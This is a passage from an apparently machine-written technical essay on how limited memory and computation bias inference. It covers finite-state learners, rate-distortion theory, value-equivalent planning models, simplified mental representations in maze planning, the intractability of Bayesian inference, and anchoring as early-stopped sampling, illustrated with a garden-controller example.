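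Balanced evidence can have the same effect. Wilson gives two agents five memory states each, starts them in states 2 and 4, and shows them two high and two low signals. None of the six possible orders brings the agents closer together. In two of them, the agents are likely to end at opposite extremes. In the other four, one agent moves to an extreme while the other returns to where it began.

Wilson offers this as an explanation of a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same studies of whether it deters crime. Nearly all of them ended up more convinced of their original view. The model reproduces that outcome but leaves out the experimenters' idea that people reinterpreted the evidence and could even take flaws in opposing studies as support for their own side. Wilson's agents read every report correctly but fail to act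 on some.

This kind of polarization is also temporary. Both agents follow the same rule, and each will eventually leave its extreme state. After enough signals, an agent's starting state has no effect on which state it is likely to be in.

### When there are more possible truths than memory can track

Leung found that when there are more than two possible truths, a learner with few memory states may do best to ignore some of those possibilities. As a result, learners can disagree permanently.

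Suppose the soil could also be loam, with all three types equally likely. Each reading names one type, and is 1.5 times as likely to name the correct type as each of the others. A controller with three memory states could use one for each type and always guess the type named last, which would be right 43% of the time. Or it could ignore loam and use all three states to distinguish clay from sand. It would then always be wrong on loam but right 69% of the time on the other two, for an average of 46%. In this comparison, ignoring loam is better whenever the correct reading is less than three times as likely as each wrong one. If the correct reading is five times as likely, the rule that considers all three soils is right 71% of the time, and the rule that ignores loam 64%.

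Leung proves a broader version for problems with an even number of possible truths, all equally likely and equally easy to detect, and the same number of memory states. Among rules that treat all the truths they consider alike, the best one ignores some truths if the signals are noisy enough. With four truths, this happens whenever the correct signal is less than about 2.7 times as likely as each wrong one. With eight, the threshold is about 6.7. Outside such symmetric problems, the best truths to ignore are those that are unlikely, unimportant or hard to tell apart from another truth. For any given problem, the neglect disappears once the learner has enough memory.

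A learner that never considers a hypothesis can never come to believe it. If two business partners each ignore the possibility that their own ability is low, each will blame the other for bad results, however many results they see together. Agents with the same priors, goals and evidence can also disagree permanently if one has more memory than the other. Suppose there are three hypotheses with priors of 40%, 30% and 30%. The signals distinguish the second from the third fairly well but provide almost no evidence about the first. An agent with one memory state has to give the same answer every time, so it chooses the first hypothesis and is right 40% of the time. An agent with two states can do better by ignoring the first hypothesis and choosing between the others, so it never agrees with the one-state agent. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time when the second or third hypothesis is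 true, its overall success rate is 54%.

Leung compares this neglect to several known human biases, including the tendency to treat correlated reports as independent. This similarity doesn't prove that limited memory causes those biases. Leung also cites an experiment by Enke and Zimmermann in which correlation neglect was weaker in people with higher cognitive ability and disappeared when the task was very simple. The theory predicts this result, but so would other explanations based on limited attention or computation.

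### What the learner must know in advance

All these models assume that the rule's designer knows how reliable the signals are. With only two kinds of signal, both equally reliable, the learner's moves hardly depend on this knowledge, but its confidence does. If the five-state controller treats its readings as 60% reliable when they are really 52%, it will be 83.5% sure in its extreme states, but its long-run success rate will be no better than 58%. With more kinds of signal, the moves also depend on the probabilities, because the designer needs them to identify the strongest signals.

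Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, relax this assumption. The designer knows only a range of possible signal probabilities for each hypothesis. Before each signal, an adversary who can see all past signals and memory states chooses from that range. The lowest error that a learner can guarantee still shrinks exponentially with memory. Their upper and lower bounds on this error are at most one memory state apart, so their rule with one extra state does at least as well as any rule without it.

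For the soil controller, the two bounds coincide. If the adversary can make each reading anywhere from 60% to 80% reliable, the worst it can do is choose 60% every day, so five memory states can still achieve a success rate arbitrarily close to 83.5%. This requires that the ranges for the two hypotheses do not overlap. If the adversary can produce the same readings on clay as on sand, no learner can guarantee a success rate above 50%.

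The learner in Wilson's model also expects a very long wait before acting, and a different expectation can produce a different bias. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, fixes the chance of having to act and makes one signal almost conclusive. The best rule is then to jump to the extreme state as soon as that signal appears and never leave, unless the learner starts out nearly sure of the hypothesis the signal favours. A learner following this rule can be wrong forever, even if all its later evidence points the other way. Hu also proves that when neither of two signals is fully conclusive, no finite memory can match a Bayesian's decisions exactly, so some bias is unavoidable.

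Finally, the models assume that the learner follows a rule chosen in advance. Wilson proves that the agent would never gain by departing from the best rule on a single occasion, whatever its memory state. This result depends on the process having the same chance of ending in every period. With a fixed deadline, the agent's memory state could give it some idea of how much time was left, and it might then want to break the rule.

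Leung describes finding the rule as generally intractable when there are more than two possible truths, so an agent with very little memory could hardly find it by itself. A designer, evolution or a training process would have to find it beforehand.

### A biased network with lower error

In *Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias*, Maechler, Soni and Stocker (2026) tested whether training alone would produce this bias. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in its internal activity. The researchers limited the networks' memory by adding noise to every artificial neuron at every step. The networks saw a series of samples, judged which side of a boundary the source's average lay on, and then estimated that average. Training rewarded only accurate estimates and did not penalise contradicting the earlier judgement.

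A network with access to its earlier choice learned to rely on that choice when its memory was noisy. This shifted its estimates towards the side it had chosen, which is a form of confirmation bias. Its typical error was still lower than that of a network without this access.

An extreme case shows how a biased estimate can still be more accurate overall. Suppose the true average is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the agent remembers only that it correctly chose the positive side. Its best estimate is 5. If the true average is 1, this is worse than guessing 0, and estimates for values near 0 will always be too far from 0. But over all possible values, the typical error (the root mean square) is 2.9, compared with 5.8 for an agent that has also forgotten its choice and always guesses 0.

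The biased network's advantage came from the information in the remembered choice, an input the other network lacked. The bias was a side effect of using that information well. Maechler and colleagues had earlier found the same bias in people doing this task, and it persisted when they gave detailed feedback and paid for accuracy. If carelessness caused the bias, both should have reduced it. Researchers dispute whether a bias that lowers overall error counts as rational, but either way, training to reduce error probably would not remove it while memory stays noisy.

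## What a compressed model leaves out

The agent that remembered only whether an average was above or below zero stored one bit about it, which was enough to halve its typical error. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, gives the smallest average error possible with a given number of bits of memory.

The theory treats a memory as a channel. A value x goes in, a reconstruction x̂ comes out, and a distortion function d(x, x̂) gives the cost of recalling x as x̂. The rate R is the average number of bits of information that the reconstruction carries about the original. If x follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance s², and the cost is the squared error, the lowest possible average cost is

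D = s² × 2^(−2R).

Each extra bit cuts the average squared error to a quarter, which halves the typical error. With no bits, the agent can only answer with the mean, and its average squared error is s².

Suppose the garden controller records soil moisture, which averages 30% with a standard deviation of 8 points. With one bit per reading, its typical error is at least 4 points, and with two bits it is at least 2 points. It can get close to these limits only by encoding many readings together. If it has to encode each reading separately, the best use of one bit is to record whether the reading was above or below 30%, which gives a typical error of 4.8 points.

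### The pull towards the mean

The errors of the best code do not scatter evenly around the true value. If a reading lies x above the mean, the code reconstructs it, on average, at

(1 − 2^(−2R)) × x

above the mean. With one bit the factor is three-quarters, so a value two standard deviations above average comes back at 1.5. The controller recalls a moisture reading of 46% as 42% on average, and a reading of 14% as 18%. With half a bit, the value at two standard deviations comes back at 1.0, and with two bits at 1.88.

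This pull comes from making the best use of an imprecise record. If the record shows only that a reading was high, the reading is more likely to have been moderately high than extremely high, so the best guess lies nearer the mean. The controller's memory is correct in one sense, because when it recalls 42%, the true readings average 42%. Multiplying every recalled deviation by 4/3 would remove the pull, but it would also magnify the random error and raise the average squared error by a third, so a designer who wants to minimize squared error should leave the bias in place, even knowing its exact size.

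The pull also appears with values that don't follow a bell curve. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, give the general form of the best code. The probability of recalling x as x̂ is proportional to

q(x̂) × exp(−β d(x, x̂)),

where q(x̂) is how often the code produces x̂ overall, and β is larger when more bits are available. The first factor favours common answers, and it matters more as β falls.

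Suppose the controller keeps a diary of wet and dry days with a budget of 0.45 bits a day, and one day in three is wet. The best code gets 10% of days wrong, including 21% of wet days but only 4% of dry days. A compressed record therefore makes rare events look even rarer. With a smaller budget, the diary would contain still fewer wet days, and with no budget it would contain none.

### Experiments that vary capacity

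In *Duration reproduction under memory pressure*, Zang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured the pull while varying how much people had to remember. Participants watched a grey disk for 0.5 to 1.7 seconds and then held down a key for the same length of time. They also had to remember the colours of one, three or five squares. The four experiments, each with 16 people, differed in when participants had to hold the colours in mind.

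When people pressed a key to reproduce how long a disk had been on the screen, they generally made short durations too long and long ones too short. Holding more colours in mind while the disk was on the screen made this bias stronger. When people held the colours in mind only while pressing the key, the number of colours had no significant effect on the bias, although more colours made all the reproductions longer. This fits a limit on how people record the duration, since they have already stored it by the time they press the key.

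Zang and colleagues instead explain the result as a Bayesian estimate from a noisier measurement. The two explanations are hard to separate because noise limits how much information a measurement carries. If a Gaussian quantity is measured with Gaussian noise that has a third of its variance, the measurement carries exactly one bit about the quantity, and the best Bayesian estimate has the same three-quarters factor. In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, Sims (2018) treats rate-distortion theory as a special case of Bayesian models that specifies where the noise comes from.

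By the formula above, that special case also predicts that confusions between two stimuli become exponentially rarer as the penalty for confusing them rises, and that the drop is steeper when more information gets through. Sims found the exponential pattern in nine published experiments on tastes, colours, musical timbres and other stimuli, but he had to estimate the penalties from the same confusions he was explaining. A harder test used an old experiment in which people identified spoken consonants at six noise levels. The theory predicted how steep the drop would be at each level without any fitting, and the data followed the predictions closely.

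Jakob and Gershman's version has artificial neurons that learn q(x̂) from experience, so recall should be biased towards recent items as well as common ones. They predicted that this bias would grow with the number of items in memory, and confirmed it in existing data from 90 people who remembered either one colour or three. In data from another 120 people, recall shifted towards the most frequent colours, and shifted further after a four-second delay than after a half-second one. Crawford, Landy and Salthouse (2016), in *Spatial Working Memory Capacity Predicts Bias in Estimates of Location*, extended the idea by predicting more bias in people with less working memory.

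### How the error measure decides what to drop

When an agent has several things to record, the best code depends on how it weighs errors. Suppose the controller also records soil temperature, which has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and it adds the squared errors in moisture and temperature. The variances are 64 for moisture and 4 for temperature. With two bits, the best code uses both on moisture, which reduces the moisture error from 64 to 4, and records the temperature as average every day. It divides only bits beyond the second between the two quantities. But if an error of one degree matters as much as an error of four points of moisture, the best code with the same two bits gives one to each quantity.

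This result can change again if reconstructions must also be realistic, meaning that as a group they have nearly the same distribution as the originals. A reconstructed temperature that never changes would have a small squared error, but it would not look like real weather. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) reports that when the realism requirement and the error limit both bind, every component gets some bits.

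Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, use the MP3 audio format as an everyday example of compression. An MP3 file needs about a tenth of the bits of an uncompressed recording, partly because it stores frequencies less exactly when the human ear has trouble telling them apart. The file can therefore sound good but be a poor record for an engineer who later wants to measure those frequencies.

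People's errors also depend on the penalty for each kind of error. Sims reanalysed an experiment in which people earned points for identifying tones by loudness. When all errors carried the same penalty, the penalties he inferred from their mistakes were symmetrical. When overestimates lost more points than underestimates, the penalties he inferred for the same people became lopsided.

A good code also depends on which patterns are common, so it can fail when they change. Bates and Jacobs describe an experiment in which certain pairs of colours tended to appear together. People were not told about the pairs, but their memory for the displays steadily improved as they learned a shorter way to store them. When the experimenters removed the pattern, this code no longer saved space, and performance fell back to its original level.

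### Models that are right only where it matters

So far, the agent's task has been to reconstruct what it observed. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) instead derives the best way for an agent with limited capacity to predict a changing quantity, assuming a linear system with Gaussian noise. An agent that plans can discard even more information, because many correct predictions don't affect what it should do.

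Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes this precise for agents that learn from rewards. Such agents often plan by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update. Let v(s) be a provisional value for each state s, and let a policy be a rule for choosing actions. The updated value of s is the average, over the actions that the policy might take, of

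r(s, a) + γ × (average of v over the next states),

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a, and γ discounts future rewards. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them. It can be wrong about anything that leaves those updates unchanged.

A model can support perfect planning even when the KL divergence between the true environment and the model is infinite. Suppose the controller can water heavily or lightly each evening. Heavy watering keeps the beds moist with probability 0.95 and light watering with probability 0.90, and moist beds are worth 10 points. Heavy watering also floods the garden path on 30% of evenings, but the controller's model gives flooding a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Since only the beds earn points, the model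 still gives the correct values of 9.5 for heavy watering and 9.0 for light watering, and the controller makes the best choice.

Now the owner introduces a penalty of 5 points for flooding the path. Heavy watering is now worth 9.5 − 1.5 = 8.0, so the controller should switch to light watering. But in its model, heavy watering is still worth 9.5, so it keeps watering heavily and loses an average of one point every evening compared with the best choice. Telling the controller the exact penalty does not help, because its model doesn't include the probability of a flood. The error is systematic, since leaving out a harmful side effect always makes the action that causes it look better than it is.

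A designer can guard against this by requiring the model to give correct updates for more functions, including ones that depend on the path. But every addition rules out some simpler models, and if the sets include all policies and all functions, only an exact model qualifies. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticises older ways of learning a model for putting effort into irrelevant parts of the environment. The flooded path was irrelevant until the goal changed, so a designer can safely leave such parts out only by knowing which goals the agent will have.

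A model for a fixed task can leave out a great deal. Grimm argues that value equivalence explains the success of several systems that plan with learned models, including MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The usual alternative, maximum likelihood, fits a model to everything the agent observes, whether or not it affects the value of any action.

### How people simplify a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people leave out details in this way. They call a simplified version of a task a construal. In their experiments, a construal c is the set of obstacles that a person takes into account when planning a route through a maze. Its value is

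VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step costs one point, so taking an obstacle into account costs as much as one extra step.

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, one of which blocks the direct 10-step route, and the shortest open route takes 12 steps. A construal with only that obstacle, if that is enough to find the open route, scores −12 − 1 = −13. A construal with all seven obstacles gives the same route and scores −19. With an empty construal, the agent plans the direct route and gets stuck at the obstacle. Leaving out the other six obstacles doesn't make the route longer. Obstacles can only close routes, so if the best plan in the simplified maze also works in the real one, no shorter route exists.

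In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes. Each maze was an 11 × 11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the centre and seven other obstacles. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those the model was likely to include and those it was not. This division predicted which obstacles had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, with an effect size of 0.52, large by the usual convention.

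Awareness ratings depend on what people say they noticed, so another experiment tested 78 people's memory directly. The obstacles disappeared after the first step, and participants later had to say which of two positions an obstacle had occupied. Some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. The model predicted how accurate people were and how confident they felt.

People might also remember obstacles just from looking at them or moving past them. Ho and colleagues therefore showed 88 other people the same patterns for the same length of time, but gave them a task that needed no planning. Another 80 people followed a trail of markers along the route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. It also remained a significant predictor alongside ten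 alternatives, including distance from the route and the by-products of ordinary search.

These results show which obstacles people take into account, but not how they choose them. The researchers' program found the best construal by making a plan with every possible set of obstacles, which means 128 plans for seven obstacles and more than a billion for 30. Ho and colleagues say that this procedure is not meant to describe what happens in people's minds.

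### Building the model during planning

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out a paradox in choosing a simplification before planning. To find out exactly how much it would lose by leaving an object out, an agent has to run a simulation that includes the object, which takes more work than planning with everything in the first place. Their just-in-time model avoids this problem by adding objects only when the plan runs into them.

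1. Plan a route using only the obstacles in memory. At the start, this is just the central cross.
2. Imagine taking the next step, and check the real scene for an obstacle there.
3. If there is one, add it to memory and plan a new route from the current position.
4. Continue to the goal, sometimes forgetting obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

The agent never has to compare one construal with another. In tests on 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model included fewer obstacles, on average, than the value-guided model of Ho and colleagues. It also best balanced route length, computation and memory under most of the penalties that the researchers tried. The value-guided model did better when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for memory. When the penalty was large for computation and small for memory, including every obstacle from the start worked best.

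Chen and colleagues then compared both models with human behaviour. They used the earlier maze data and new experiments in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of bumpers. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did.

| What people did | Just-in-time | Value-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered maze obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
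| Uncovered hidden maze obstacles (two experiments) | 0.88 and 0.95 | 0.65 and 0.74 |
| Remembered bumpers | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Remembered bumpers in scenes designed to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The maze memory results hardly distinguish the just-in-time model from the value-guided model, because the two models' predictions correlated at 0.95. The experiments with hidden obstacles distinguish them better, but their design somewhat favours the just-in-time model. People had to move a mouse over each obstacle to see it, so they could not know in advance which ones mattered, whereas the value-guided model calculates its construal from the complete maze.

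The last experiment avoided this problem because all the bumpers were visible. People had to say which of five bins the ball would fall into. Some bumpers lay in the ball's path but made no difference to the bin. Others would make a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. The value-guided model predicted that people would ignore the first kind and remember the second. They remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted.

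This is evidence against the idea that people's models contain only what affects the answer. People seem to include whatever they come across while simulating, so they include some things that make no difference and miss some that would. If two routes look equally good and one is blocked near the end, a value-guided planner always takes the block into account, while a just-in-time planner notices it only if it happens to try that route first, and then has to replan from where it is. Its errors therefore depend on where its simulation starts as well as on what is at stake, although Chen and colleagues found no overall loss of performance in their tests.

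The just-in-time method has an advantage when goals change. If the owner starts to care about the garden path, an agent that can look at the path while planning can add it to its model, while a controller that learned its model from the beds alone has no record of the path. But the method depends on being able to look again, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on scenes that stayed in view and were still except for one moving object, with a handful of relevant obstacles. They suggest that in familiar places, people may begin with landmarks they already know and fill in the rest as they plan.

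## How unfinished computation biases inference

An agent with the right model, and enough memory to hold it, can still reach wrong conclusions if it has to act before it finishes calculating what the model implies about its evidence. The direction of the error depends on the method of calculation, and often on where the calculation started.

Researchers usually study this problem with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables directly influence others and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct influences. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some variables after observing others. The garden controller could use a network of possible faults, such as a blocked pipe or a stuck valve, to work out why a bed is dry.

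The most direct method of inference adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of unobserved variables that fit the evidence. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, and each extra variable doubles the number. At a billion combinations a second, 50 unobserved variables would take 13 days and 60 would take more than 36 years.

### When exact inference is hard

Some networks allow inference without considering every possibility separately. If the controller has to estimate whether it rained on day 15 of a 30-day month from unreliable gauge readings, there are about a billion possible sequences of wet and dry days. But each day's weather depends directly only on the day before, so the controller can work through the month one day at a time, carrying forward one number for "wet" and one for "dry", and finish after a few hundred multiplications.

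In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cooper's result therefore rules out a fast general method only if P, the class of problems that fast methods can solve, differs from NP. Most computer scientists believe that it does, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026.

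The result also concerns the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that it applies if the network can have any shape and the agent can observe any of its variables. Exact methods are much faster on some classes of network.

The most useful restriction is on tree width, which is roughly the largest number of variables the agent must consider at once. A chain of days has a tree width of 1. A 10 × 10 grid of garden beds, in which each bed's moisture depends on its neighbours', has a tree width of about 10, so exact inference needs tables with a few thousand entries instead of a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. On a 100 × 100 grid, a single table would need more than 10³⁰ entries. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that exact inference is tractable if the tree width is small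 and each variable has few possible values, but that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximate inference tractable.

### Why approximation alone is no cure

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a network's probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard, as is computing them exactly. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, add that this holds even if the agent observes only one variable, provided that the network can contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Tiny probabilities cause trouble, for example, for a simple sampler that simulates the network many times and keeps only the runs that match the evidence. If the evidence had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the sampler needs about a million runs to get one match.

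Many cognitive scientists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner and answer the charge of intractability by saying that the mind approximates. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij tested this answer on a calculation that many such models use, finding the most probable explanation of some observations. Finding the best explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable, or one whose probability exceeds any fixed level, even 1%.

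Modellers often find that approximate algorithms are quick and accurate, which seems to contradict these proofs. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms succeed on a subset of problems with helpful structure, while the models are meant to cover all problems. They propose stating which restrictions hold in the mind or its environment, and then proving that these make the calculation tractable. Small tree width is one such restriction, but it also makes the exact calculation tractable, so the tractability comes from the problem's structure rather than from the approximation.

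Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, asks how much an agent with limited computation can gain from evidence when choosing an action. The agent knows the process that produced a signal but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. For example, the controller might receive a fault code from its pump and have the pump's program, but no list of what the codes mean. Calling a repairer is worth 10 points if the pipe is blocked and 6 if it is clear, while waiting is worth 4 if blocked and 10 if clear. A controller that ignores the code and always calls the repairer gets at least 60% of the best achievable payoff, whatever the code.

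Liu proves that if P differs from NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee more than this, even 61%, after every signal and for every possible signalling process. The limit holds even if the pump has only two possible codes. Choosing at random helps a little. If the controller calls the repairer with 60% probability, it can expect 7.6 points in either state. Guaranteeing more than 76% is again intractable, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

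The difficulty comes largely from the word "every". If the agent only has to do well on average over signals, and there are few possible signals, sampling works. The agent simulates the process many times for each state, counts how often each signal appears, and picks the action that does best according to the counts. To reach a fraction c of the best average payoff with a failure probability of δ, it needs a number of simulations proportional to

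(K + log(1/δ)) / (1 − c)²,

where K is the number of possible signals. Going from 90% of the best payoff to 99% therefore takes about a hundred times as many simulations. Liu's hardness results, like Cooper's, describe the worst case, so they do not mean that most real signals are hard to interpret.

### A sampler that stops early

Under reasonable assumptions, there are also distributions from which a computer can draw samples quickly even though it cannot calculate their probabilities efficiently, according to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an explainer from Princeton's LIPS research group. One widely used sampler is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which in its simplest form works as follows.

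1. Start from an initial guess.
2. Propose a random change to the guess, as likely to be upwards as downwards.
3. If the new value is more probable given the evidence, move to it.
4. If it is less probable, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value's probability to the old one's. A value half as probable gets accepted half the time.
5. Return to step 2.

The sampler needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities. Both have the same denominator in Bayes' rule, P(e), which cancels, so the sampler avoids the long sum that makes exact inference hard. If it runs long enough, it visits each value in proportion to its exact posterior probability.

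Early on, its values depend on the initial guess. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, show that under mild conditions the bias after t steps is at most

M × rᵗ,

where M depends on the starting point and r is a number below 1 that depends on the problem and on the size of the proposed changes. If each step removes 20% of the remaining gap on average, r is 0.8, and 0.8⁵ = 0.33 of the gap is left after five steps. A controller that starts from 10 minutes of watering when the evidence supports 40 would then average 30.2 minutes. Like the interrupted controller's pull towards 0.50, this is systematic error. Ten steps would leave 11% of the gap, and twenty would leave 1%.

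Statisticians usually deal with this bias by running the sampler for thousands of steps and throwing away the early values. That works only if r is not too close to 1. A sampler that makes small changes can get stuck if a range of very improbable answers separates two plausible ones. With r at 0.9999, the sampler would need about 11,000 steps to remove the same fraction of the gap that five steps remove at 0.8.

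An agent that pays for each step should stop while some bias remains. If a step costs c, in the same units as the error, and bias is the only error that matters, the total cost is M × rᵗ + c × t. This is lowest when another step would remove just as much bias as it costs, which leaves a bias of

c / ln(1/r).

For the watering example, with a starting gap of 30 minutes and whole numbers of steps, the best stopping points are as follows.

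| Cost of a step, in minutes of error | Best number of steps | Bias left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9.8 minutes |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.8 minutes |
| 0.02 | 26 | 0.09 minutes |

Making the penalty for each step ten times smaller raises the best number of steps by only about ten, because later steps remove less bias than earlier ones. Lieder and colleagues simulated the full algorithm and found that the best number of steps was around ten or fewer over a wide range of penalties. All the values from so short a run would normally be discarded.

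Some decisions stay the same under even more bias. If the true chance of rain is 90% and an unfinished calculation gives 70%, an agent that only has to predict "rain" or "no rain" still predicts rain. The bias changes the prediction only if it moves the estimate across 50%.

### Treating linked quantities as independent

Variational methods replace the exact posterior P with the closest distribution Q in a simpler family. "Closest" usually means having the lowest KL divergence D(Q‖P). A common family treats all the unknown quantities as independent, which saves a great deal of computation because the agent no longer has to store or calculate how they vary together.

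The controller might use such a method to estimate the moisture of two beds that have no probe. The same rain falls on both, so if one is wetter than expected, the other probably is too. Measure each bed's moisture in units that give it a variance of 1, and let the correlation between the beds be 0.9. If Q gives each bed a bell curve with variance v and the right mean, then, apart from a constant,

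D(Q‖P) = v / (1 − 0.9²) − ln v.

This is lowest at v = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the controller reports 19% of the true variance. That is the variance that would remain for one bed if the controller knew the moisture of the other. Its range for each bed is therefore less than half as wide as it should be, and a range it reports as 95% certain contains the true moisture only 61% of the time.

The asymmetry of KL divergence causes this overconfidence. D(Q‖P) heavily penalises Q for giving weight to combinations that are very improbable under P, such as one soaked bed beside a parched one. An independent Q can avoid those combinations only by keeping its variances small. If the controller minimised D(P‖Q) instead, it would report the correct variance of 1 for each bed, but it would need averages over P, the distribution it lacked the resources to calculate.

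The method understates some uncertainties and overstates others. The controller calculates a variance of 0.38 for both the two beds' total moisture and the difference between them. The true variance of the total is 3.8, ten times as large, while the true variance of the difference is 0.2, about half as large. The controller would therefore be far too confident about how much water the garden needs in all, and not confident enough about which bed is drier.

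Extra computing time would not reduce this error, which is approximation error in Bottou and Bousquet's terms. Stopping early adds optimization error. A standard variational method updates its estimate for one bed using its estimate for the other, then does the reverse. With a correlation of 0.9, each full round removes 19% of the remaining error in the estimated mean, so about a third of the initial error is left after five rounds, much as with the sampler.

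### Anchoring as an early stop

People's estimates tend to stay too close to a starting number, an effect called anchoring. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the result. The participants then estimated the actual percentage. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an anchor and adjust away from it, but not far enough.

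The anchoring model of Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman explains why people might stop adjusting an estimate while it is still biased towards the anchor. In the model, a person refines an estimate through a series of random adjustments, as in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, and each adjustment takes a fixed amount of time. The person makes the number of adjustments that minimises the expected penalty for error plus the penalty for time spent. Anchoring should therefore be weaker when the penalty for error is high and stronger when the penalty for time is high.

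The model also predicts that the bias grows in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the truth. It sets the number of adjustments in advance to suit the typical problem, so the same share of the gap remains whether the gap is large or small. It does so because a person who knew the distance would already know the answer. Under the stopping rule alone, an agent in the watering example that knew it had started 60 minutes off instead of 30 would take about three more steps and finish with about the same bias.

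In their 2012 paper, Lieder and colleagues compared an early version of the model with published answers from 54 people to six questions, including the length of a year on Mars and the freezing point of vodka. Most people do not know these figures but can start from a related one, such as 365 days. The model had one fitted parameter, the penalty for an adjustment relative to the penalty for error, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the average size of people's adjustments. In another published experiment, some participants had to remember eight letters while estimating. The fitted penalty was 0.31 for them and 0.18 for the others, as expected if the letters took up some of their capacity to think.

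The test is small, with only six averages, and the researchers had to assume that people's knowledge centred on the correct answers. So someone who was mistaken about Mars could appear anchored without being so.

### Experiments on predicting a bus

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) controlled what people knew by teaching them the task. Online participants saw a bus timetable and ten example departure times, and learned when a passenger had reached the stop. They then clicked on a timeline to predict when he would board.

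Each correct prediction could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent in the first experiment. Every participant worked under four payment schemes in random order, which combined a penalty of 0 or 30 points per second with a penalty of 0 or 10 points per unit of error. In the first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, participants came up with their own starting points. In the second, with 43, participants first judged whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time. On half the trials, that time was three minutes after the first bus was due, and on the others it was three minutes after the second.

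The researchers estimated how far people moved from their starting point towards the true departure time.

| Cost of time | Cost of error | Adjustment, own starting point | Adjustment, suggested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both costs had the predicted effects in both experiments. Averaged over the other condition, charging for time cut adjustment from 51% to 31% in the first experiment and from 37% to 28% in the second. Charging for errors raised it from 32% to 50% and from 27% to 38%. The results of the second experiment count against Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich's earlier theory that people adjust only from anchors they came up with themselves.

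The percentages overstate anchoring. The experimenters drew each departure time at random, and participants knew only when the passenger had arrived. Even an ideal Bayesian would have predicted times that were too late for early buses and too early for late ones, much like the pull towards the mean in compressed records. The differences between payment schemes are better evidence of anchoring, because participants had the same kind of information under all four.

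### What the model leaves unexplained

The suggested times affected people's predictions much less than the model implies they would if people had started from them. In the one timetable that Lieder and colleagues quote, the buses are 20 minutes apart, so the two suggested times would be too. If people started from those times and covered 30% of the distance to the truth, 70% of the difference, or 14 minutes, would remain between their predictions. The average predictions differed by only 2 minutes (12.1 after the late suggestion and 10.0 after the early one), and the starting points that the researchers inferred from the answers were only 3 minutes apart. On most trials, people therefore probably started from some other point that the model does not specify.

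People also adjusted when they had no financial reason to. When participants were charged for time but not for errors, the best number of adjustments was zero, because they earned less for a careful prediction than for an instant guess. They still moved 20% of the way in the first experiment and 25% in the second. They may have cared about being right for its own sake, in which case the experiment did not fully control how much errors mattered to them.

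The model also overpredicted the effect of incentives in an earlier experiment by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, where paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring by 8% rather than the predicted 42%. Because Lieder and colleagues used only two levels of each cost, their data cannot show whether people fine-tune the number of adjustments or merely switch between fast and slow thinking.

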